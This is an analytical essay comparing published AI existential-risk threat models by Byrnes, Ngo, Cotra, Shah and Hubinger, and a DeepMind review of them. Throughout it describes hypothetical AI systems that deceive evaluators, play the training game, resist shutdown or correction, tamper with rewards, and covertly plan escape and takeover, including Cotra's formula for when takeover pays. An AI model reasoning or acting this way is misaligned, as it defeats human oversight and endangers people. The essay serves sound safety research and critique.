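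The bracket measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and *α* sets how far the agent shifts its estimate in response. This is temporal-difference learning, and Byrnes assumes his agent uses some generalization of it. Once the bracket averages zero in every state, *V* satisfies the Bellman equation, *V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γV*(*s*′)].

Byrnes first described the danger as the value function differing from the reward function, which he argued was bound to happen because the two take different inputs. The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected in the comments that nobody wants them to be equal. Suppose the reward is height, so the agent earns one unit per metre at every step, and *γ* is 0.9. At the top of a three-metre slide, it earns 3 now and nothing after it slides down, so the value is 3. On a one-metre wall where it can stay put, it earns 1 at every step, so the value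 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The wall therefore has a higher value than the slide despite its lower reward. Demski said a value function matches its reward when it solves the Bellman equation for that reward and world-model.

Byrnes agreed that he had been wrong and changed the text to refer to the sum of rewards. The correction matters because value differs from reward in every reinforcement learner that works properly, so the difference alone isn't a sign of danger. Byrnes's argument requires particular mistakes about value, some of them dangerous. Demski suggested a stricter test, that the value function should never be catastrophically wrong about anything, however accurate it is on average.

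The programmer would not be safe even if the agent's value function predicted reward perfectly. The agent would then rate highly a plan to seize the button, or to break into the reward calculator and set the reward to its maximum, which researchers call wireheading. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes therefore judges each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what the designer intended, even if the change makes the agent worse at predicting reward.

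### What people will reward

Far more people work on the three learned parts than on the reward calculator, and Byrnes expects this to continue. When the learned parts are nearly good enough for AGI, he thinks most researchers will still be using simple rewards, such as points for correct answers to mathematics problems. Those are good enough for publishing papers and raising money. He imagines kidnapping a random machine-learning researcher and demanding an AI system that increases a bank balance. He bets that the researcher's reward function will contain the bank balance. The system will work well until it is clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

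Researchers will eventually want systems they can control, and without a ready solution they will experiment. They might reward the agent for text that a person approves of, or have it listen to a spoken command and place a high value on whatever concepts the command brings up in its world-model.

The programmer in the example can't write "do what I want" in machine code, because nobody knows how. Instead, she presses a button to reward the agent for what she believes it has done. She can't press it all day, and she can't always tell whether the agent did the right thing, let alone for the right reason. The agent can therefore earn reward without doing what she wants. This is specification gaming, and it would occur even if the value function predicted her button presses perfectly.

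Developers may also reward things they don't ultimately want because the agent needs them to learn. Byrnes was especially worried about curiosity. A curious agent might keep inventing and solving harder mathematics problems until it had used up all the resources it could reach. He later became less worried because he concluded that the agent needs built-in curiosity only early in training and that developers can then switch it off. But they might have to find the right time to do this by trial and error, on agents that may be trying to deceive them.

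### How the value function goes astray

Even if the reward itself is fine, the agent has to infer what was good about the rewarded situations from a limited history of rewards, and many answers fit the same history. An agent punished for lying could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught lying is bad. The programmer's good days may have been the days when the agent did as she wished, but also the days when emissions fell, she smiled and the button went down. An agent that values any one of these things would have made the same predictions so far. Valuing the wrong one is goal misgeneralization, like the parcel robot's attachment to red labels.

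The learning rule also has to attribute each surprise to a cause, and it can pick the wrong one. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date, took them for love and later found that she was coming down with the flu. Similarly, when the programmer is delighted by a design for a cheaper solar cell, the rule may raise the value of "less carbon dioxide" but not of "she asked for this". This error is hard to avoid early in training, because the rule can only credit concepts the agent already has, and the agent learns a concept as subtle as "what she wants" late.

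The agent may now value both obeying her and saving the climate. Byrnes doubts that such a mixture will be stable. He wants to eat candy and also to be healthy, so he throws the candy out when he isn't hungry, acting on the desire for health while the other is weak. Similarly, an agent that has no orders to follow this month might use the time to ensure that no later order can interrupt its climate work. A designer who meant to balance several motives can't easily predict which one will determine what the agent does.

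A goal may also become unclear as the agent learns more. At first the agent thinks of the programmer as a single rational person, and "do what she wants" is clear enough. Later it learns more psychology and finds that she wants cheap flights as well as a cooler planet, and wants different things when she is tired. It is then no longer obvious what the goal requires, whereas learning psychology doesn't change the meaning of "reduce carbon dioxide". Researchers call it an ontological crisis when new knowledge unsettles a goal in this way, and Byrnes stresses that nobody can predict when one will happen. An agent might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book and stop valuing people's lives above those of ants.

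Finally, an agent that understands how rewards shape its values has a reason to interfere with those rewards. People do this when they leave a phone across the room to avoid the temptation to check it. An agent devoted to the climate would see that the programmer's next rewards might weaken its devotion, and could avoid them. Byrnes instead wants a corrigible agent, one that wants people to remain able to correct it and turn it off. But the value function starts out random, so no agent is corrigible at the beginning, and developers must make it corrigible while it is still too incompetent to stop them.

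Nearly all of this rests on reasoning and comparisons with people. Byrnes shows that an agent could go wrong in many ways but doesn't estimate how often real agents would. He says the value function might sometimes settle on the right answer anyway, especially with simple rewards, but not reliably.

### From one agent to catastrophe

A badly motivated agent in a laboratory is not an existential catastrophe. To get from one to the other, Byrnes assumes that AI improves gradually, because he thinks a sudden leap would only make matters worse. He thus does without the leap that the classic argument needed and that Garfinkel's own scenario later brought back. He relies on six assumptions instead:

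1. The learned value function is misaligned at least some of the time, in a way that leads the agent to resist correction and seek power, and programmers can't fix this by ordinary debugging.
2. More and more groups can train such agents, and nobody can easily monitor or stop them.
3. Nobody has a widely accepted argument that a safe version is impossible.
4. Nobody has an easy, low-risk way to find out whether a proposed safety method works.
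5. A safer design does not exist, or needs many years and many new insights.
6. Once misaligned AGIs are improving and copying themselves across the Internet, things may well go very badly for humanity even if other people have aligned ones.

Given all six, Byrnes expects a series of worsening accidents over some number of years, ending in one from which humanity can't recover.

The story depends most on the first assumption and fails without it. Byrnes supports it partly by claiming that a random word from the dictionary probably names something an agent could make more of, or make more certain of, without limit. Garfinkel's objection about airplane windows applies here, since engineers don't pick goals at random. The climate example is a better argument. The programmer aimed at the right goal and narrowly missed, so that a means to her ends became an end in itself for the agent. Even this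 narrow miss is enough to give the agent a reason to prevent her from shutting it down or changing her mind, because it cares about the climate for its own sake. Byrnes adds that the human brain doesn't seem to separate means from ends either. Some researchers hope that an agent that starts out nearly corrigible will help its makers correct the remaining errors. Byrnes doubts this, and thinks an error like the programmer's might leave the agent too far from corrigible to start helping.

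The clause about debugging matters as much as the clause about misalignment, because researchers routinely fix badly motivated agents. They train an agent, see what it does, turn it off, change the reward and try again. When a boat in a racing game learned to collect points by going in circles, for example, they could add rewards for passing waypoints. Byrnes thinks this loop will keep working and producing impressive, profitable systems until an agent can plan around being turned off as easily as a person packs a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed.

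That is also why the fourth assumption is so important. With a cheap and trustworthy test, developers could discard bad agents before release, and even rivals who distrusted one another might agree on what to check. Careless developers would still cause harm, but they would be ignoring a known danger. Byrnes doubts that any test environment can reliably identify bad agents, because whatever an agent learns there, it will keep having new thoughts and seeing new opportunities after release.

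The second, third and fifth assumptions explain why people don't stop. If only a few groups could train these agents, they might agree to wait until someone had solved the problem. If someone proved that no safe version was possible, everyone would have a shared reason to give up, but without that proof they keep experimenting in the reasonable hope that the next method will work. If a safer design existed and performed about as well, people could switch to it. Byrnes defends the fifth assumption only briefly, arguing that nobody can build AGI yet, so people will probably have one way to build it before they have several. That makes a period with only one design likely, but doesn't show that the period will last for years.

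Only the sixth assumption turns terrible accidents, from which people would recover, into an existential catastrophe. It is also the least supported step in the story. Byrnes argues that misaligned systems would have advantages over aligned ones. They can steal, lie and start wars or pandemics, and they needn't get people with different beliefs to agree on a response. They may also have a head start or keep their existence secret. One commenter was about 80 percent confident that things would go fairly well if even one of the competing AI factions shared human values, because the factions would bargain instead of fighting. Byrnes had no confidence either way. Each side would have to verify that the other had not hidden a backup copy that could break the agreement later.

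Other commenters doubted the series of accidents. They argued that early systems would be too weak to do anything shocking, and that later ones would be clever enough to wait until they could win. One described an agent that escapes the laboratory and spends years secretly gathering resources. Another thought it would more likely stay and charm the institution that built it, until it was in control while the staff still believed they were. Byrnes replied that an early AGI might need a supercomputer, know only one way to break into others and leave traces when it did. If the first version took two years to train and its improved successor took 18 months, there would be time for visible failures. He didn't think the question of whether accidents would come first affected what researchers should do now, since the secretive scenario only made things worse.

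By 2026 Byrnes had moved closer to his critics. In his revised account, the agent tells its makers what they want to hear, and humans may lose control all at once, because the agent may wait until it is fairly confident of success, as people usually do before launching a coup. The change affects what governments could do, because they would not get the warning and some reason to act that a series of accidents would give them.

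### Must the agent keep learning?

The distrust of testing depends on Byrnes's assumption, which many readers thought unlikely, that all three learned parts keep changing after release. The learning might happen in one extremely long run that starts from random numbers, as he thinks it does in the brain. He gives several reasons why the parts must keep changing. An agent that picks up an idea in conversation has to change its world-model to retain the idea, and its value function to learn when the idea is worth using. Breaking a problem into parts also requires new values. If the agent wants a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would get it one, it has to start valuing the smaller laser too.

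Demski found this picture implausible as a forecast of what engineers would do. In 2021 they mostly trained a system once, on large and varied data, and then left its weights unchanged. GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor, could pick up a new idea during a conversation without any change to its weights, and a separate memory could store the idea for later. He found the points about values more interesting, but thought new designs might deal with them too. He had come to think that a network trained on enough variety will learn how to learn. Byrnes doubted that successors to GPT-3 could do what people want from AGI without something like continual updates.

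Another commenter proposed a middle way: developers keep releasing updated versions, which over a few years might have much the same effect as continual learning. This would still weaken the story, because each version stays fixed between updates and developers can examine it before release. An ontological crisis in the seventh year would have to happen within a single conversation or go undetected when developers test a new version.

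In a comment written for his newsletter, Shah disagreed with some details of Byrnes's post but called it a good threat model to think about, mainly because it was fairly concrete about what AGI would look like. He also found its account of how people would build that AGI and how it would cause trouble plausible. In February he had said that nobody had compelling examples, and he did not call this one compelling. He added that the details were worth getting right, because a change in the story could change which research was worth doing. Byrnes thought the story implied that safety researchers should study this design, treat the human cortex as a prototype and, above all, find out exactly how rewards change values in the brain.

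### Brain-like AGI and language models

After developers built their leading systems around language models, Byrnes kept his threat model but narrowed its scope. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. In it, Byrnes says that he is working on "brain-like" AGI and that language models are profoundly different. He says that predicting one from the other because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

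Byrnes accepts that language models are mostly not ruthless. He argues that any system that achieves impressive things must find the right actions in one of two ways. It can have goals for the future and search for actions that achieve them, which he calls consequentialism, or it can predict what a skilled person would do and copy it. Byrnes thinks the first method is ruthless by default. For example, a system whose goal is to make a human happy has a reason to drug them. He thinks language models owe nearly all their abilities to the second method, and the people they imitate are not ruthless.

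But he doesn't expect imitation to take AI as far as superintelligence. He expects somebody either to invent a different kind of AI or to change language models until they too rely fully on consequentialism. He thinks the first is more likely, and he expects both to end badly unless someone solves the alignment problem in time.

To explain the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry with no outside help. He thinks this is fundamentally impossible for language models of the early 2026 kind. To build one new science on another, a model would have to store its discoveries in its own weights, and something would have to decide which ones to keep. If the model kept whatever seemed right, its errors would pile up, so the choice has to depend on what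 works. After enough centuries of this, little of what the model learned from people would remain.

This is the old dispute about continual learning again, and the critics' best reply challenges the last step of the argument, that the model's good character would fade. One critic, who was also studying continual learning, agreed that the model's weights would probably have to change but thought its character could survive. Developers could keep training that character as the model learned, and the model could interpret new lessons in light of the values it already had, as people often do. The critic thought it more likely than not that this would keep an AGI well behaved, and was somewhat less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes has shown that values from early training could fade, but not that developers would be unable to renew them.

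Another critic argued that evolution favored ancestors who seemed like good allies, and that most people became good allies as a result, partly because a double life is hard to keep up. The critic said developers could put the same pressure on AI systems, with the advantage that they can look inside the systems and rerun their choices. Byrnes answered that a schemer can copy whatever a kind agent does, so the pressure gives kindness no advantage. He thinks people are kind because of particular innate rewards, which nobody yet knows how to write as code. His main reason for thinking that a solution probably exists is that most people are mild.

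The theory does make some predictions about language models. Commenters pointed out that reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of their training, and one asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if they stayed benign even when it dominated. He described three results that would trouble him:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped the imitation stage, trained a model purely on rewards for checkable answers, and got a benign system.
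- He would probably be confused if rewards had changed a model so much that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognizable language, and it was still benign.
- He might be confused if reward training produced answers that the original text predictor would almost never have given, even with clever sampling.

He said that confusion was weaker than a change of mind. He also said that spending a large share of computing power on rewards would not be enough, because what matters is whether the effects of imitation have disappeared.

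One reader of the dialogue had a more basic complaint, that Byrnes was describing a worrying hypothetical rather than anything that exists. Byrnes pointed to his argument that people should prepare for uncertain dangers by weighing costs and benefits. He notes there that some hypotheses are true, and that nobody should demand 99.9 percent confidence in a catastrophe before trying to prevent it. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or perhaps sooner or later. The reader still felt that Byrnes was reasoning from things he had defined himself.

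The complaint is a weak objection to preparing, because it would apply to any technology that people have yet to build. It is stronger as a criticism of the evidence. Byrnes treats language models as a different kind of thing, so neither years of helpful chatbots nor a chatbot that lies can hardly count as evidence about his story. The remaining evidence comes from the reward-driven agents of the 2010s and earlier, which he says anyone who built them will remember as ruthless whenever they worked at all. Those agents mostly played games and had a single score to maximize, and none had a concept of a programmer or of what the programmer wanted.

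## Answers built on large neural networks

Byrnes built his agent from named parts, so he could point to the one that would hold its goals. Researchers who started from the networks that companies were already training couldn't do that, so they had to argue that goals would form somewhere inside one large network and that ordinary training would tend to produce the wrong ones.

### Ngo's two accounts

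Richard Ngo wrote his first answer before Shah gave his talk. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he tried to make the most compelling case that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. The early ones had little to do with modern machine learning, and the recent ones were short and scattered. He had planned only to summarize other people's arguments, but the report grew until it mostly represented his own views.

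*AGI safety from first principles* centers on what Ngo calls the "second species" argument. People control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually do these things better. If they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose its chance of a worthwhile future.

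This argument applies to almost any agent that is much more intelligent than people and has goals that conflict with theirs, which is presumably why Byrnes wanted something more specific. A programmer who accepts the argument still doesn't know which part of her system would hold the conflicting goal, how the goal would get there or what she could change to keep it out.

Ngo was more definite two years later. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) describes a single large network with two kinds of output, one that predicts what the network will observe next and one that chooses actions. Developers train the second by reward on a wide range of tasks.

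A large neural network might only follow heuristics, going straight from what it sees to what it does. Or it might pursue goals by representing the outcomes its actions could lead to, rating them, and choosing the actions that lead to the best ones. A warehouse robot that grabs anything with a red label is following a heuristic, while a robot whose goal is an empty red shelf will look for the key if somebody locks the door. Ngo counts an outcome as a goal if the network's learned ratings reliably rank it high, regardless of how the reward function would score it.

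He expected networks to pursue goals more as they became more powerful, and he divided their training into three phases:

1. The network learns to plan towards a range of outcomes that went along with reward. Rewards only roughly match what people want, so some of these goals are bad.
2. The network comes to understand that it is a trained system and how people judge it, which researchers call situational awareness. It can now hide a bad goal that training would otherwise have removed.
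3. The network becomes too capable for people to supervise, and its goals carry over to situations for which nobody prepared it.

The phases have no sharp boundaries. Ngo links the first mainly to flawed rewards, the second to deception and the third to goal misgeneralization.

He expects the goals that last to be the ones that training reinforced in many different settings. Honesty and obedience may be among them, but training also rewards sounding persuasive and gaining information or resources in almost every setting. People can train away the bad goals as long as they can spot them. Later, as tasks grow longer and harder to check, training rewards the bad goals more and the good ones less.

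Ngo also doubts that the good goals would survive the third phase. Obedience and honesty are constraints, and a more capable network finds more ways around them. A positive goal such as human wellbeing might carry over, but if the network had learned a slightly wrong version of it and was no longer obedient, it wouldn't let people correct the mistake. Developers would have to get the positive goal right before the network could outwit them.

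Ngo, Chan and Mindermann based *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) on Ngo's 2020 report. They complained that most writing about the risk relied on abstract concepts, and that the writing about deep learning, including that report, was very informal. They chose one development model, in which a company trains a network by prediction and then by a reward function learned from human judgements. Unlike Byrnes, they assumed for simplicity that training ends before release.

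They also collected evidence. In one experiment, people rewarded a claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be gripping the ball, and people rewarded it. In another, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent still collected keys skilfully, though most were now useless. Ngo and colleagues themselves asked an early version of GPT-4 questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Earlier tests of this kind had been inconclusive, but GPT-4 answered 85 percent of the questions correctly.

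These results show flawed rewards, a misgeneralized goal and some situational awareness in three different systems, but no single network with all three. The paper also leaves open whether, and to what extent, a network without a separate planner pursues goals.

The paper is more convincing on why such a problem would not go away as networks improve. Suppose an agent has learned one model that predicts what situation its actions will lead to, and another that predicts how much reward each situation brings. Improving the first model makes the agent less clumsy, but if the second is biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. The usual remedies for poor generalization could therefore do harm.

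The DeepMind team's *Threat Model Literature Review* praised Ngo's account for describing a mechanism that researchers could test, but found no clear reason why the three phases should come in that order. The order matters because if a network became firmly honest before it understood its own training, it would have no bad goal to hide when the second phase began.

### Cotra's story of Alex

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told a much fuller story in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). A company called Magma trains a network called Alex to do scientific research, and copies of Alex eventually seize power. Cotra argues that such a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

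- Companies race forward. They train the most powerful systems they can, and don't pause before those systems could defeat all of humanity combined.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far. Larger networks and harder tasks are enough to produce a system that advances science by itself, without any change in the basic training strategy.
- Companies make only a naive safety effort. They work hard to make systems behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

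Cotra finds the assumption about training plausible, though she doesn't defend it. She adopts the other two for the sake of argument. Conversations about takeover tended to turn into disputes over how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to know what would happen if people did only the obvious things. The risk from a given kind of system depends on the chance that people build it and the chance of catastrophe once they have. Cotra argues about the second and leaves the first mostly open.

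The story is also simpler than what Cotra expected. In it, Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and keeps it in the laboratory until it is ready, in a world that earlier AI systems have hardly changed. She thought it more likely that many specialized systems would improve over years of use. But she also thought there was a more than 5 percent chance that AI this transformative would arrive within ten years, and that the sooner it arrived, the more likely it was to be developed in roughly this way.

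Alex sees a computer screen and produces keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then trains it to imitate people at work, and finally trains it with rewards. This last stage is split into episodes, such as a game or a programming task, and training pushes Alex to earn as much reward as possible by the end of each one. Some rewards are automatic, but many depend on what people think of Alex's work. In some games, Magma shows Alex a way to cheat, but gives it much less reward for winning dishonestly than for losing honestly.

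Magma does try to make Alex safe. When its engineers find bad behaviour, they change the training to penalize it, then check new examples to see whether the behaviour has stopped. Cotra expects this to work so well that eventually no test they can devise shows Alex doing anything wrong.

Under the racing and scaling assumptions, Alex becomes a formidable planner. Magma wants a scientist, so it sets tasks that call for long plans and unexpected solutions, and by the scaling assumption Alex learns to handle them. Alex also comes to understand its own position. Cotra thinks this requires no brilliant insight, because machine learning research is one of the jobs Magma wants Alex to do, and people keep telling Alex what they like. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks. Withholding such knowledge would destroy much of Alex's commercial value,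 so a company that is racing wouldn't do it.

The next step depends on errors in human judgement. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by keeping quiet than by telling the truth. Modern evaluators surely have blind spots too. Wherever they do, a system that aims at approval will outscore an honest one, and everywhere else the two will score the same. An honest system can therefore at best tie, and only if Magma removes every situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more reward. Cotra calls the approval-seeking strategy "playing the training game".

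As part of its naive safety effort, Magma can hire more thoughtful evaluators, ask Alex to justify its choices or set traps for it. Each measure changes which behaviour earns the most reward, usually for the better, but Alex is still learning to earn reward. Some people suggested to Cotra that training might favour honesty anyway because it is an especially simple strategy. She thought it risky to bet that training powerful enough to produce a scientist would fail to find a strategy that reliably earned more reward than honesty.

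In the laboratory, the result is no worse than what advertisers and flattering employees do. Then Magma releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex, which work much faster than people. Some of their research goes into better chips and better versions of Alex. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

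At some point, Cotra argues, Alex can expect more reward from taking control than from carrying on. One can write this as a condition. Let *a* be the reward Alex expects if it carries on, *b* the reward after a successful takeover, *c* the reward after a failed one and *q* the chance of success. If *b* is greater than *a*, and *a* is greater than *c*, trying pays when

*q* > (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*).

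With *a* = 70, *b* = 100 and *c* = 0, Alex should wait until its chance of success is above 70 percent. If it tries too early and Magma catches it, Magma responds with a large penalty, as it does to any bad behaviour under the third assumption. If that lowers *c* to −100, the threshold rises to 85 percent. Alex then waits longer, but no finite penalty would rule out an attempt that was certain to succeed. Under the racing assumption, Magma also keeps making Alex more powerful after the warning.

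Alex may not care about reward at all. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting friendship and prestige. Cotra argues that Alex could still pursue almost any motives better if people could no longer retrain it or switch it off. It might have learned to want to help people, which she thinks is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips. But to survive training, an Alex that wanted to help would have had to play the training game as well as any other, so its behaviour in the laboratory would not distinguish it from an Alex with quite different goals. She sees no particular reason to expect Alex to be the helpful kind.

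She considers the objection that few people are psychopaths, so few AI systems should be. She replies that ordinary people also rebel when a group that doesn't share their values has near-total control over them. That is a fair point about people, but it assumes that Alex has interests that Magma's control would frustrate. Whether training produces such interests is the main thing in dispute.

The argument about flawed feedback is the strongest part of the story, because it assumes only that evaluators make mistakes and that the system can predict them. It establishes that training would favour some dishonesty. Whether that dishonesty would grow into a takeover depends on how Alex behaves in a world unlike its training, and the evidence on that is hard to interpret. If researchers stop finding bad behaviour, their methods may have worked, or the system may have learned what they test for.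 Nobody can safely test this by giving a system a real chance to take over. Cotra expected the two sides to keep citing the same results for years. She wasn't confident even in her conditional claim.

### Shah's program search

The DeepMind reviewers praised Cotra's clarity about her assumptions, but thought that she might have included too much. Magma could have released Alex in stages, and any training method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose much the same threat. Shah's own model, which appeared in public for the first time in *Threat Model Literature Review*, leaves the training method out altogether. In its place he puts a very crude search:

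```
θ ← random numbers
repeat N times:
    δ ← small random changes
    if better(θ + δ, θ):
        θ ← θ + δ
```

Here *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers in a network. At each step, the search changes them by random amounts drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The test called *better* compares how well the old and new versions do on the training task, and the search keeps the new version only if it does better. Nobody would train a large network this way, because it would take far too many steps. Real training calculates which direction to move the numbers. Shah claims that whatever method leads to AGI will amount to a search through possible programs, and so will have similar safety properties to this one.

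The comparison requires four conditions:

- The search is large, so *N* is a very big number.
- Feedback is frequent and detailed enough that most steps carry some information.
- The space of possible programs is rich, as it is for deep networks with many adjustable numbers.
- The task is hard enough that only a program with powerful abilities can do well on it.

Shah meant this to cover a scaled-up text predictor, a system trained on tens of thousands of tasks at once, and many agents learning together in a complex environment.

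He then asks what the search would find. Working out the consequences of one's actions helps with nearly every hard task, so he expects something that approximates an ideal planner:

```
generate all possible plans
for each plan:
    use W to predict the consequences C
    score C with M
carry out the plan with the highest score
```

*W* is an accurate model of the world, and *M* is the measure the program uses to compare outcomes. The search tests only how well the program does at its training task, not what *M* is, so *M* can differ from the test called *better*.

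The planner becomes dangerous if *M* has two properties. It must be misaligned, which here means that it diverges significantly from how people would judge outcomes. It must also be resource-unbounded, so that a program with far more resources could score far higher. Someone who wants to finish a crossword has little use for a second power station, but someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always use one. With paperclips as *M*, Shah scores three plans:

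| Plan | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Print "xpiqn" forever | No extra paperclips | About 0 |
| Order paperclips from the designer's bank account | The order arrives, then the designers notice and turn the system off | 1,000,000 |
| Appear obedient while secretly preparing to escape human control, then make paperclips | People can no longer interfere | Astronomically large |

The planner chooses the third plan. It may find one that scores even higher, but any plan with a score that high must leave people with little power, since they would otherwise use the resources for something else. The same reasoning applies to any other misaligned measure with no upper limit.

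This closes the gap in Shah's 2021 slides, because both halves of the story are now about the same object, a program the search found. He deliberately left out the details of training so that the argument would still apply if companies changed their methods, and so that readers wouldn't get distracted by side issues.

The omission has drawbacks, several of which the team listed. It is hard to judge how likely the story is with any particular technology. The third plan is also much more complicated than the other two, so a program that can't consider every plan is less likely to think of it, although some dangerous plans are short to describe. Shah says a key uncertainty is what the approximation would look like and whether the argument would still hold for it. The condition on *M* is also still an assumption. A researcher who wants training to produce a harmless *M* can't learn from this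 model what data or rewards to use, because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked on the missing question of which network training would select among those that behave equally well. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, he compares three such networks to three Christians. Jesus shares God's aims. Martin Luther cares about following the Bible and studies it to find out what it requires. Blaise Pascal, who represents the deceptive network, doesn't care about following the Bible but behaves well to stay out of hell.

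If early accidents in training strongly affect the result, Hubinger expects a network to understand its situation before its aims are quite right. Making those aims long-term is then easier than teaching it to find out and follow what its makers really want. If training reliably leads to the same result, the outcome depends on whether it favours simplicity or speed more. A deceptive network can have a very simple aim, but it needs extra computation to work out how to behave. Hubinger thinks simplicity will matter more as networks grow, so he expects deception in both cases. The reviewers liked the level of detail but saw no clear reason why a network's aims should become long-term.

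### The DeepMind review

The team examined ten threat models from the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical. They left out accounts in which the risk comes mainly from people's bad decisions about how to use AI. Six of the ten were the models by Ngo, Cotra, Shah and Hubinger, and Christiano's two stories about influence-seekers and measurable goals. The other four were Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, Nate Soares's prediction that abilities will outrun alignment, an argument by Michael Cohen and colleagues about agents that interfere with their reward, and Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that nobody can stop.

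The team sorted the ten threat models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. A threat model involves specification gaming if any of the training feedback is bad, where good feedback rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do. The team admitted that this definition is strict, since one bad example among a huge number would count. They used goal misgeneralization in its usual sense. The two paths to catastrophe are a system seeking power in service of a misaligned goal, and harm from complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

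| Technical cause | Misaligned power-seeking | Interaction of several systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and colleagues | Critch; Christiano on measurable goals |
| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano on influence-seekers; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | None |
| Goal misgeneralization | Soares; Hubinger | None |

Half of the models fall in one cell, and the team concluded that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than five independent views would be. Cotra says Christiano influenced her views on alignment the most, Ngo and colleagues took the term "situational awareness" from Cotra, and Shah was on the team that sorted the models. The team also pointed to the two empty cells as possible gaps, since nobody had written a well-known story in which several systems with misgeneralized goals interact disastrously.

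*Threat Model Literature Review* lists missing detail about development or training as a weakness in four of the ten cases. Carlsmith's argument has no development model, which makes it hard to derive research questions from it. Christiano doesn't explain why training would find influence-seekers, Cohen and his colleagues say little about how people are likely to develop AGI, and Shah omits most of the training. But the team also praised Cohen's and Shah's accounts for applying to many ways of building AGI, and warned that Ngo's specifics could become outdated. The team wanted to balance detail against generality but had no rule for doing so.

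The team then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe if it did cause one, leaving aside how likely that was. In their answer, people reach AGI with few fundamental innovations by scaling up the kind of network they were already training with human feedback. Flawed feedback and misgeneralization together produce a misaligned consequentialist that seeks power and avoids being caught by deceiving people. The team considered Cotra's threat model the closest published one to their own.

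### Does the system need to scheme?

In the discussion that followed, one commenter was surprised that anyone considered this the most probable failure. Human feedback already rewards actions that mislead people, the commenter argued, so a story of disaster doesn't need to add a system that reasons about consequences and deceives people to gain power. The commenter thought Christiano's story about measurable goals, in which people get what they measure, was a likelier default because it leads to disaster with fewer assumptions.

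One of the DeepMind researchers, speaking only personally, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. The researcher argued that a good detail should keep most of the story's probability and suggest a solution, and that deception does both. If people can turn a system off, and it has bad goals but never thinks about deceiving them, it will ask for their help with those goals and they will stop it. The researcher guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment would be about twenty times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Deception also suggests a solution, because a system that deceives people has in some sense worked out that they would object. Researchers could try to extract that knowledge, which may be easier than teaching the system everything people value.

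The commenter doubted that the knowledge would take such a convenient form. People mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and they behave better around others without thinking about it. Training on human approval might produce habits like these, and someone searching the network for thoughts about deception wouldn't find any. The DeepMind researcher found this plausible but still thought people could reasonably hope to notice. Another participant pointed out that even self-deception leaves traces, since people often give different answers when they have to bet money.

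Someone else asked how misleading habits could add up to a catastrophe if no system wanted power. The commenter answered that companies would hand most of the economy to AI because it was profitable, and that systems that gained power by misleading people would tend to make more profit. Competition would then select for power-seeking even if no system planned it. This story is coherent, but it isn't clear that it makes fewer assumptions. It assumes less about the inside of the network but more about society, which would have to let such systems run nearly everything while the measures go wrong.

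### Where the authors stand now

Victoria Krakovna, a member of the DeepMind team, later wrote that she still endorsed both the grid and the consensus model and often used them in talks. She was mainly uncertain whether language models would become goal-directed enough for deception, and how likely deception was compared with other sources of risk. If she extended the grid, she would add Soares's later argument that honesty is hard to separate from general ability, and would probably put it under specification gaming.

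Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Rob Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025 for an 80,000 Hours podcast released in 2026. Shah says that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, including his own, but that he has seen no convincing argument that it is the default outcome. He thinks ordinary alignment research will probably prevent it.

His objection to Cotra and Carlsmith concerns the length of training tasks. He agrees that companies could easily train a system to be deceptive by accident, and says this may even be likely. But he says they won't run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a year. They might use tasks that last a week or at most a month, so the natural prediction is a system that takes every opportunity to raise its score by the end of the week, whereas taking over the world serves much longer-range goals.

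This affects whether a takeover attempt is worthwhile. If Alex counts only the reward it can collect by Friday, *b* includes only the takeover reward that arrives by then. For a plan that needs months, *b* is probably smaller than *a*, so the attempt isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. Shah's own model has the same weakness because a score that stops counting on Friday gives a program less reason to gather resources without limit. Ngo assumed that training tasks would grow longer, and Cotra assumed that Alex might develop lasting motives other than reward. Shah accepts that short-range deception might generalize to long-range goals and has no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think we should expect it.

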